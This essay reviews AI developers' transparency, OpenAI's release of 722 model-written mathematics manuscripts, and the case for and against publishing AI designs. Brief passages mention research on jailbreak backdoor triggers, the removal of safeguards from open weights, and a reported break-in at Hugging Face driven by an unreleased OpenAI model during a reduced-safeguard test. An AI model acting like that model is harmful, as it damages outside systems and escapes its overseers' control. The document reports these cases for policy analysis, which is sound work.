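The most systematic comparison of companies is an annual index of foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as data, computing power and code. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use, company policies and accountability.

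Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. They then discussed the results with the companies.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
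| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

The fall in scores in 2025 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, partly because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and made others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The 2024 average had risen largely because companies used those reports to publish new information, so fewer reports would have lowered the scores even with the old indicators. Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence of a change. AI21 Labs, for example, gave a figure for its training computation in 2024 ($6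 \times 10^{23}$ operations) but none for its 2025 model, although it still had one of the highest scores.

The total is also a poor measure of openness about architecture, because a detailed description of the architecture earns one point, the same as a policy to protect whistleblowers. The category for information about the model itself has only four indicators, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all of them, according to Stanford CRFM. A company can disclose some of a model's basic properties and still score zero, because the point for basic properties requires all of them, including size. Companies outside that list did not necessarily describe their architecture, since they could have earned a point for something else in the category.

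Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores particular models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. All three companies have since released newer models, for which the scores are only indirect evidence.

### Architecture, data, computing power and tests

The GPT-4 report and the 2025 index together show which kinds of information are hardest to find.

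| Item | GPT-4 report, 2023 | Flagship models in the 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A transformer; no size or layout | Six of 13 companies scored nothing for information about the model |
| Data | Public and licensed sources; no list or amounts | One of the least transparent topics |
| Computing power | Only relative to GPT-4 itself | One of the least transparent topics |
| Evaluation | Many test scores, with some checks for test questions in the training data | Many test scores, often without enough detail to repeat the tests |

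Companies disclose most about evaluation, often in a system card, which describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. GPT-4's system card covers risks including bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and explains how outside specialists tried to make the model misbehave. An engineer could not reconstruct the model's architecture from these test results.

Test results can be hard to interpret because, if the questions were in a model's training data, its score may reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results. It also disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on part of the training set for a mathematics benchmark. In 2025, Wan and colleagues judged that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its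 tests. Outsiders can't measure this overlap without the data.

Outside researchers often test more than the model itself. Basdevant and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which may add a moderation filter, standing instructions or a search tool to the model. Someone who tests a chatbot through its website tests all of these at once and may be unable to tell which part produced a refusal or a correct answer.

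A laboratory may also publish safety information only after people have started using a model. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that an AI governance expert had called the report "meager".

### Open weights with and without the data

Several developers publish much more, though most of them stop at the training data.

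| Model | Detailed architecture | Weights | Training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | No | No | No |
| Mistral Medium 3 | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of these seven, only OLMo comes with everything another team needs to repeat the training, except the computing power. The reports on the other open-weight models describe the designs well enough for others to reuse them, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's attention method. But a researcher who wants to know whether Qwen's mathematical ability comes from its architecture or its data cannot retrain it with only one of them changed.

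Some companies publish the details or weights of some models but not others. In August 2025, OpenAI published the number of layers and weights of its two gpt-oss models, which it had withheld for GPT-4. Mistral has released the weights of many models, but not those of Mistral Medium 3. Meta, known for its open-weight Llama models, released Muse Spark without its weights in April 2026, then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

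Open weights also don't guarantee a high score in the index. The five companies with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the eight without, but much of the difference comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. DeepSeek publishes its equations and GPU-hours but scored only 32, because most of the indicators cover other things, such as where data came from and who uses the model. Despite its low score, DeepSeek's technical reports are useful to an engineer who wants to build something similar.

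### Reasons for secrecy

Commercial advantage is the best-documented reason for withholding information. OpenAI cited competition in the GPT-4 report, and sources told the Financial Times that DeepMind's rules were meant to protect its commercial advantage. Commercial interest can also favour disclosure. The four companies in the index that mainly sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for openness about data, computing power and other resources, possibly because their customers ask for such information. IBM may also have less to lose than OpenAI because its models do not compete to be the most capable. Neither explanation has been tested.

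OpenAI also gave safety as a reason, but it didn't explain how knowing GPT-4's number of layers would help someone do harm. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is worried about misuse or about competitors, because either worry would lead it to withhold the design. A partial test is whether companies also withhold information that would be of little use to an attacker. Stanford HAI notes that the 13 companies share little or nothing about the environmental impact of their models. It is difficult to see how water or electricity figures could help anyone misuse a model, so safety can't be the whole explanation. A competitor could use the electricity figure to estimate the size of a training run.

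Legal exposure is a plausible reason for withholding training data, though companies have rarely stated it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over books. A developer that lists its sources makes it easier for other rights holders to sue, which would help explain why developers of open-weight models publish their architectures and withhold their data. But the GPT-4 report doesn't mention legal risk, and it came out before most of the copyright suits over language models. Data is also expensive to collect and clean, so competition could explain the same pattern.

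Theft is a strong reason to guard weights but a much weaker one to hide an architecture, because a thief could use stolen weights immediately but not a stolen architecture. The 2025 index has an indicator for whether companies disclose how they prevent the theft of weights. OpenAI did not mention theft when it explained what it had left out of the GPT-4 report.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

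Companies can also publish what a system produced without describing the system. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from what OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model". The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI has kept the model's design secret, whereas a blueprint on Zenodo describes a design but reports no results.

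OpenAI put the papers on GitHub, with rules for citing and revising them. It would have had difficulty using either main archive. Zenodo does not accept papers that are essentially a model's output, and arXiv limits each submitter to two new papers a month, so one submitter would need 30 years to post them all. On GitHub, however, readers depend on OpenAI to keep its promise that earlier versions will stay public.

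OpenAI had taken advice from AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The company had approached some of AGMAI's members about an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. They are unpaid and have no power over OpenAI's decisions. The group urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed only part of this advice.

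| Published | Not published |
|---|---|
| The manuscripts, under an open-source licence | The model's name, architecture and weights |
| Computer-checkable proofs for about 42% of the main results | Checkable proofs for the rest |
| Short summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 families | The prompts |
| An average cost per result, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | The computing power behind those three hours |
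| The approximate number of problems posed, 4,000 | The problems the model failed to solve |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describe most of what OpenAI released. OpenAI reports the compute in units that only it can convert into arithmetic operations, as it did in the GPT-4 graph.

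#### Errors and checking

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

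Many of the proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, but that is much less work than checking a long proof by hand. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant. Only one of those seven had a formal proof.

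Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Readers disagreed about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other people's work better.

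These difficulties concern the mathematics, and experts can resolve them without access to the model, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to publishing results alone. If a company reports that a secret architecture halves the cost of training, outsiders have nothing comparable to check.

Even in mathematics, claims about the model itself are much harder to verify. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the 372 families, about 9% of the 4,000 problems, don't give a success rate. Sutherland wants it to publish the failures as well. Some of the questions are so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself, and OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If it did choose them, it may have picked problems that suit it, and the number it solved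 would be weaker evidence of how it handles other people's questions.

The missing information also matters in a dispute over credit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Without the prompts or training data, other mathematicians have little evidence to judge either account.

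#### Results before models

OpenAI had announced results from unreleased models several times before. In July 2025 it reported a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that the company left questions about the architecture and the cost per problem unanswered. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at ten research problems. In May 2026 an internal model disproved a geometry conjecture, and OpenAI says outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI released ten more results in August. The October release was much larger, and a company representative acknowledged that about half the results had not been fully verified.

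OpenAI says it aims to help mathematics progress. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the company may also have wanted to draw attention away from the Navier–Stokes dispute and to raise its value before a planned stock market launch, though both motives are inferences. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed it as the start of a new era.

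According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August 2026 and was still working out in late September how to make its mathematical abilities more widely available. On 29 November, nearly eight weeks after the manuscripts appeared, Infobae described the model as unreleased, so mathematicians could check the proofs but could not give the model their own problems.

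## The case for releasing designs openly

Mathematicians can check OpenAI's proofs without seeing the model that wrote them, but most claims about AI systems are harder to check from outside. Many researchers therefore want developers to publish designs as well as results. They also argue that publication lets more people do research, spreads control over AI, protects authors' credit and keeps the public informed. The reasons for releasing a model's weights may not apply as strongly to posting a description of its architecture.

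### Outside scrutiny

Publishing designs lets outsiders look for faults that developers overlook in their own systems. If outsiders catch some of these faults, AI research should become more reliable and AI systems safer. Basdevant and colleagues list wider scrutiny and reproducible research among their reasons for openness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), suggested that outsiders might help most with safety. A team gets frequent, objective feedback on how well its system performs but much less on how safe it is, so it can more easily deceive itself about safety.

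Outsiders have overturned claims about architectures before. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who found that properly tuned LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, beat several newer designs.

Gundersen and colleagues also tried to reproduce 30 AI studies, the ten most cited from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the authors. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven studies whose authors had shared both code and data (86%), and five of the 15 for which only the data was available (33%).

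The other ten studies in the data-only group were not necessarily wrong. Five gave no result because time ran out or the paper was unclear. "Partly reproduced" can also mean little, since one study earned that label after the team had completed one of its ten experiments. Poor documentation did not seem to matter as long as the authors had shared their code. The problem most closely linked to failure was a mismatch between the dataset named in the paper and the version online.

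Coakley and colleagues applied these two rates to their 56,800 conference papers. Besides the 64% of experimental papers from 2024 that had open code and open data, another 27% had only open data. Papers with private data add nothing to the total, so the estimated share of reproducible papers is:

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64$$

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The rise reflects a real change in what authors share, but the percentages are very uncertain. The 86% rate comes from only seven studies and has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 97%. The calculation also assumes that rates from a few famous older papers apply to every paper in every year. Authors who share code may be more careful in general, which would make sharing partly a sign of good work rather than its cause. Shared code also doesn't always run. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier test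 in which Collberg and Proebsting could run the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers.

Formal rules do not seem to explain the increase in sharing. Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, and the fifth introduced an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues compared trends in seven kinds of documentation before and after these changes. Documentation improved faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce. They also found that conference papers with an author from a company were documented about as well overall as academic papers, so companies' secrecy lies mainly in what they choose not to publish.

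A good description may be enough for some designs even without code. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raff, who reimplemented the algorithms in 255 machine-learning papers from scratch and reproduced 63.5% of them. That is nearly twice the rate Gundersen's team found for papers without code, perhaps because the two studies chose different papers and counted success differently.

However, all this evidence comes from papers that somebody chose to check, and most preprints may never get that attention. The papers in Coakley and colleagues' study had already passed peer review, and those that Gundersen and colleagues tested were among the most cited in the field. Nobody knows how many preprints get a close reading. At 40 hours each, checking the papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would take about 10,000 people working full time for a month. Many of those papers would need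 less time, but volunteers could still check only a small fraction. If nobody reads the programmer's paper, its errors will remain, and the programmer may take the lack of criticism as approval.

### Access for people outside the large companies

Some important research requires a large model, which few organisations can afford to train. Developers who release their models let people without money or an institutional post do research they otherwise couldn't. The research group EleutherAI has made this argument and released its own models, including Pythia.

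EleutherAI formed in July 2020 to build a public replication of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper but not released. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), an account of the group's work, most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group released models with 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion weights, each the largest public English-language model of its type at the time. In a statement on a US Senate website, Stella Biderman, the group's executive director, said the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models.

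EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* argues for release on safety grounds. Future dangerous systems might be scaled-up transformers with no fundamentally new architectural ideas, so safety researchers should study large transformers now, while they are not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Some of that work requires the weights, especially interpretability (the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers). Small models are not an adequate substitute because some abilities appear only in larger ones.

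EleutherAI also argued that withholding its models would achieve little. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that a simple design worked when scaled up. Well-funded groups could then build their own models, and several did. The group gives no calculation for the 99%, so the figure is best read as a strong opinion. EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do.

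If EleutherAI is right about GPT-3, evidence that a design works can matter more than the design itself, and an untested design provides no such evidence.

Open weights have made some findings possible that a description could not. For example, researchers needed Meta's trained Llama 2 model to show that it could regain its performance with a much smaller memory after they added latent attention. As an example from safety, Basdevant and colleagues point to research on universal jailbreak backdoors, hidden triggers that make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Researchers can study how such a trigger gets into a model, and whether further training removes it, only if they can train the model themselves.

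The strongest objection to releasing designs openly is that a design is of little use to people without computing power. EleutherAI's history supports this objection. The group relied on donated computing power, and the largest model it trained that way had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. EleutherAI still describes large-scale AI research as limited to a few organisations by its high costs and the unusual skills it requires. Basdevant and colleagues concede that even adapting a large open model can require a substantial investment in GPUs.

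An outsider with only a published architecture can train small versions, but can't use them to study abilities that appear only in large models. This objection is weaker when the weights are released, because running a finished model costs far less than training one.

### Concentration of power

If only a few companies know how to build the most capable AI systems, they will have a large say in how everyone else uses them. Publishing the designs would spread that control by letting more groups build such systems. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warned that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over advances in AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, called the fear of such concentration justified but noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the field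 should be.

Bostrom's conclusions about openness depend on the period he considers. In the short run, openness spreads existing methods at little cost, because any number of people can use the same algorithm. He expected this effect to be positive but small, because so much was already public in 2017.

Over a longer period, openness also affects how much companies invest in new research. A company that can't keep an idea to itself may earn less from it and so spend less on finding the next one. But it could still profit from being first, or from owning something the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom compares this to a mining company that invents a better way to extract ore and still gains from using it on its own deposits, even if competitors copy the method. He concludes that a single developer's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress, but that the effect of requiring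 all developers to be more open is unclear.

Bostrom's main long-run concern was the race to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. If all the competitors have the same algorithms, the race will be closer and a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits. But a close race makes it harder for the leader to stop. Suppose a developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe. With a year's lead, it can delay and stay ahead, but with a month's lead, delaying would let a less careful competitor overtake it. Bostrom therefore thought that openness about science and code could increase the risk of catastrophe, even though it spreads power.

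He also considered a compromise in which developers publish freely now and stop when the systems become dangerous. Much of their early work would have spread by then even if they hadn't published it, so publishing it would do little to make the final race closer. However, others would have less reason to trust a developer's promise to share the benefits if the developer could withdraw it just when it mattered.

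Large companies may also gain the most from openly published ideas. When everyone has the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data matter more, and the largest companies have the most of both. The transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs also suggests this.

Openness can favour small groups if ideas are scarcer than hardware. Suppose a system depends on ten insights, and a large company is twice as likely as a small one to find each of them. If neither publishes, the large company is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to find all ten. If nine are already public, it is only twice as likely to find the last. The example assumes that the insights are independent and that both companies can afford to build the system. Bostrom left open whether hardware or ideas would be the main constraint. Training costs make it unrealistic to assume that a small company could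 afford to build today's frontier models, so publishing an architecture probably helps other well-funded developers more than it helps individuals.

### Credit and defensive publication

A dated public record can show that an author described a design first, which earns credit and can prevent someone else from patenting it later. Bostrom notes that publishing also lets researchers show their skill to potential employers. This matters more to independent authors, who have no well-known institution to vouch for them.

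Defensive publication means publishing an invention to stop others from patenting it. It relies on prior art, the knowledge already public when someone applies for a patent. Under the US patent statute, as reproduced by the US Patent and Trademark Office, an applicant generally cannot patent an invention that a publication described before the application's effective filing date.

According to the USPTO's *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art*, an online document counts as prior art from the day it went online if interested people with ordinary skill in the field could have found it with reasonable diligence. Nobody has to prove that anyone read it, so a preprint can block a patent even if it has had no scientific influence.

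A design posted online may not count as prior art if readers could not reasonably have found it. In *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard* (2018), a US appeals court ruled that a technical report in an online library did not count because the library listed reports only by author or year, its keyword search was unreliable, and a reader might have had to skim hundreds of unrelated titles. A Zenodo record with a clear title and abstract should be easier to find, but one called "update" might not be. If Zenodo limited a record's visibility because the author's account was new, a patent applicant might argue that nobody could have found the design during that time.

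An applicant can also dispute a document's date. The author can then point to DataCite's registration time and to a copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. Examiners accept the copy's date unless the applicant gives reasons to doubt it. The programmer could save the record and the file there on the day of publication.

Under USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability*, the document must also contain enough detail for a skilled person to make the claimed invention, using existing knowledge and without undue experimentation. Examiners presume that a document meets this standard until the applicant shows otherwise. The author need not have built the invention or proved that it is effective. In one case, colour pictures in catalogues did not block a patent on a rose, because breeders could not reproduce the plant from them.

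By that standard, RWKV's published equations would probably block a later patent on the same recurrence. A phrase such as "modular memory blocks that can scale infinitely" probably would not, since a skilled engineer would still have to invent the memory. But examiners may use whatever a vague document does teach as evidence that the invention was obvious.

Defensive publication has limits even when the document is clear:

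- Another company can still patent a genuine improvement on the design.
- The author gains no right to stop others from using the design, and no protection against patents that already cover parts of it.
- The publication can count against the author's own later patent application, although US law allows some exceptions.
- A company can use the design in secret without applying for a patent at all.

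A more general objection is that rewarding whoever publishes first encourages people to publish before they have tested anything. An author could post a hundred loosely described modules and later claim credit for any system that resembles one of them. Patent law discourages this by requiring detail, but academic credit has no equivalent rule. Readers have to compare the early description with the later system and judge how much of the work the first author did.

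### Public accountability

AI systems affect people who had no part in building them, and neither the public nor regulators can judge a system they know nothing about, which suggests that developers should publish what they are making. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI (2018), quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, holds that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", though it also allows restrictions when misuse would endanger public health or safety. Basdevant and colleagues add that regulators and independent researchers need tools to assess large systems, and that people harmed by a closed system's decision may have no way to challenge it.

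The best evidence for this argument concerns data. Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used to train many language models, is public, so researchers have been able to document hate speech and low-quality text in it that no description of an architecture could have revealed.

Publishing the architecture may be the wrong way to help society prepare for advanced AI. Bostrom argued that society mainly needs to know a project's capabilities, goals and plans, and that technical details and code contribute much less. For example, the public learned more about how people might misuse GPT-4 from its system card than it would have from the model's number of layers.

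Architectural details have some public value. Outsiders can use a model's size and the amount of training data to estimate the computing power used to train it, then check a company's claims about cost or energy use. But a company could publish those numbers without describing how the components work.

### What each argument requires

The arguments support different kinds of release, and an untested blueprint benefits from only some of them.

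| Argument | A detailed architecture alone | Code or weights | An untested blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | Readers can check the equations and build small versions | Readers can repeat experiments and examine a trained model | Readers can look for contradictions but have no results to check |
| Access | Helps people who can train small models | Weights let people study a large model without training it | May give others ideas |
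| Power | Mostly helps groups with their own computing power | Weights also help people who can't train a large model | Probably little effect |
| Priority | Strong if the description is clear and easy to find | Code can supply missing detail, but weights add little | Credits the author's ideas, and may block patents if detailed enough |
| Accountability | Helps outsiders check size and cost | Lets auditors test behaviour, though they also need information about data and use | Shows what the author hopes to build |

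Establishing priority is the best reason to publish an architecture without code or weights, and the only one that applies even if nobody reads the paper. Scrutiny is also a good reason if the author can find competent readers. The arguments about access and power depend much more on weights, which most independent authors don't have because they have never trained a large model.

The most useful addition to a blueprint would be code for one component and a small experiment comparing that component with a standard design. An ordinary computer is often enough. Other people could then repeat the experiment and might find a mistake before anyone pays for a larger one. The code would also record exactly what the author had worked out by the release date, which would strengthen a later claim to credit.

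## Safety concerns about publishing capability designs

Code and test results make a published design more useful to everyone who reads it, including people who might do harm with it. Publication could lead to harm in four ways:

- Someone who could not have invented the design uses it to build a system for fraud, hacking or another attack.
- Developers in general make faster progress, which leaves less time for research on keeping AI safe.
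- The design reaches developers who take fewer precautions than its inventors would have.
- The inventors find out later that the design is dangerous and cannot take it back.

Evidence about one of these concerns may be of little use in judging the others. For example, a design that is useless to a fraudster can still speed up work at every large company.

### Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues the kinds of hazard but does not estimate how common or serious they are.

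Several of Nick Bostrom's categories of information hazard apply to AI designs. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general principle, when a capable reader can work out the details alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many public ideas is the most powerful, which saves an adversary the search. A development hazard arises when progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, even without a particular adversary. A full training recipe could be a data hazard, and one sentence about why a design works could be an idea hazard, so leaving out the code doesn't necessarily make a paper safe.

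Bostrom argues that merely showing something is possible can help others repeat it. EleutherAI made the same point about GPT-3, arguing that most of the damage came from OpenAI's paper.

He also gives reasons for caution about suppressing information. The benefits of information are often so much larger than the risks that the best response is to ignore the hazard. Clumsy suppression can backfire by showing an adversary which ideas are valuable. Secrecy policies have also often served the people who hold the secrets, which is another reason to be sceptical when an AI company cites safety as grounds for withholding a design.

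### Faster progress, weaker safeguards and no recall

One concern is that rapid progress could make AI systems dangerous before anyone knows how to control them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with an international halt to AI development, so he assumes, and doesn't test, that premature superintelligence is a major risk. He argues that a halt would have to restrict research as well as chips, because better algorithms would otherwise keep improving AI on existing hardware.

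The time lost to a single design is probably short. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a design that cuts training computation by 20% is worth this many months of average progress:

$$8 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 2.6$$

Publishing a more efficient design speeds up AI development only until someone else finds an equivalent saving. It also helps safety researchers, who can run more experiments on the same budget. But publishing every such design may shorten the time available for safety work by much more in total, and a rare design on the scale of the transformer could shorten it by years.

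Keeping AI designs secret may not prevent faster development. Bostrom describes a country that is far ahead in military technology and keeps inventing. If its secrets leak faster as the gap widens, its lead stays about the same while both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. A leading AI company could likewise speed up its competitors without publishing anything.

The spread of designs to less careful developers is a more direct problem, because an architecture contains no safeguards. Developers add them later by training a model to refuse harmful requests and by monitoring its users, so anyone who builds from a published description can leave them out. Open weights come with some safeguards, but users can remove them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even harmless further training can accidentally weaken them. Three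 of the paper's eight contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which has an interest in showing that the risks of open release are manageable.

Inventors are not always more careful than others who might use their designs. According to OpenAI's investigation, summarised in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI research model was the main driver of a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, during a security test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not published the model's design, but keeping it secret did not prevent the accident.

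All of these mistakes are more serious because a published design is hard to recall. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model at any time but can never take back an open one. The same is true of a paper on Zenodo, since deleting the record does not remove the copies that crawlers have made. An author who waits can still publish next year, which is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain and potentially large. Waiting also has drawbacks, such as losing priority to a competitor.

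*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems doing science could produce dangerous knowledge so quickly that its spread becomes irreversible. It suggests structured access, in which outsiders use a system under its owner's control without receiving a copy. This works better for a trained model than for a design, because people can query a model without seeing its weights but have to see an architecture to study it.

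### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions, which it later released in stages. Critics replied with an argument from computer security, where researchers publish software flaws so that someone will fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that argument applies to AI.

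Publishing security flaws works well for software because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. In other fields the fix is much harder. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Knowing how to enrich uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help it build better shelters.

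Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much attackers and defenders gain from a publication. They look only at deliberate misuse and leave out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so finding that attackers gain more isn't enough to justify withholding a paper.

#### What each side would know anyway

Publishing a design gives nothing new to attackers who would have discovered it themselves or got it from each other. Authors often argue more broadly that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to disregard this argument, because every group can make it about the others. They recommend that authors instead make the decision they would want the whole field to make.

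The GPT-2 case gives only limited support to the argument that others would rediscover a withheld design anyway. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. Because they were replicating a model that OpenAI had already described, their work showed that secret weights give little protection once the method is public, but not that they would have come up with the method themselves.

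More recent evidence suggests that secrecy delays the spread of capabilities by months. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that on cybersecurity tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Like Epoch AI's estimate of four months, these figures compare finished models, so they don't show how long it would take to rediscover a single secret design. Scher also considers algorithmic secrets hard to protect because they are often small enough for an employee to remember.

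Defenders may also know a design before it is published. Large technology companies may be the most likely to find it independently, so publication may help little when they are the main defenders.

#### Whether each side can use it

The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight mainly helps strong research groups that narrowly missed it, code helps weaker groups, and weights help people who can't pay for training.

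An architecture is much less useful than a trained model to a lone criminal who lacks computing power. Even running a trained model can require more hardware than one person has. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released in July 2026. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced attackers. Hardware requirements offer little protection against a government or a careless company, since either may have the hardware.

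Limited computing power restricts the invention of AI algorithms much less than their use. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less than the capacity of eight H100 GPUs, or around $10^{21}$ operations, to develop. Training DeepSeek-V3 itself took about 3,000 times as many operations, by the usual rule of six per active weight per token. Scher considers clusters of eight GPUs too small for anyone to detect reliably.

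Some of the most important designs show their full advantage only at scale, so a small group may have to decide whether to publish its design without knowing how powerful it is.

#### Whether defenders can deploy a fix

Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and people adopt it. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than software. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, relying on people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

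Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train a system to avoid the detector, and screening every phone call would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from the general features of each field and have no data on how often this happens.

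Withholding can also hurt defenders. Commey models how long each group would need to find a substitute for a withheld AI system. If a group finds substitutes at rate $\lambda$ per year, and the system's usefulness to that group is $q$, release adds this much to its expected capability after $t$ years:

$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Sophisticated attackers might find substitutes for a released system at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, for average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If having the system adds the same capability, $q$, to both groups, its release raises the attackers' expected capability after one year by $0.39q$ and the defenders' by $0.50q$. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the increases are $0.82q$ for attackers and only $0.22q$ for defenders. Casual attackers gain nearly the full $q$ in both cases because they have almost no other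 way to get such a system.

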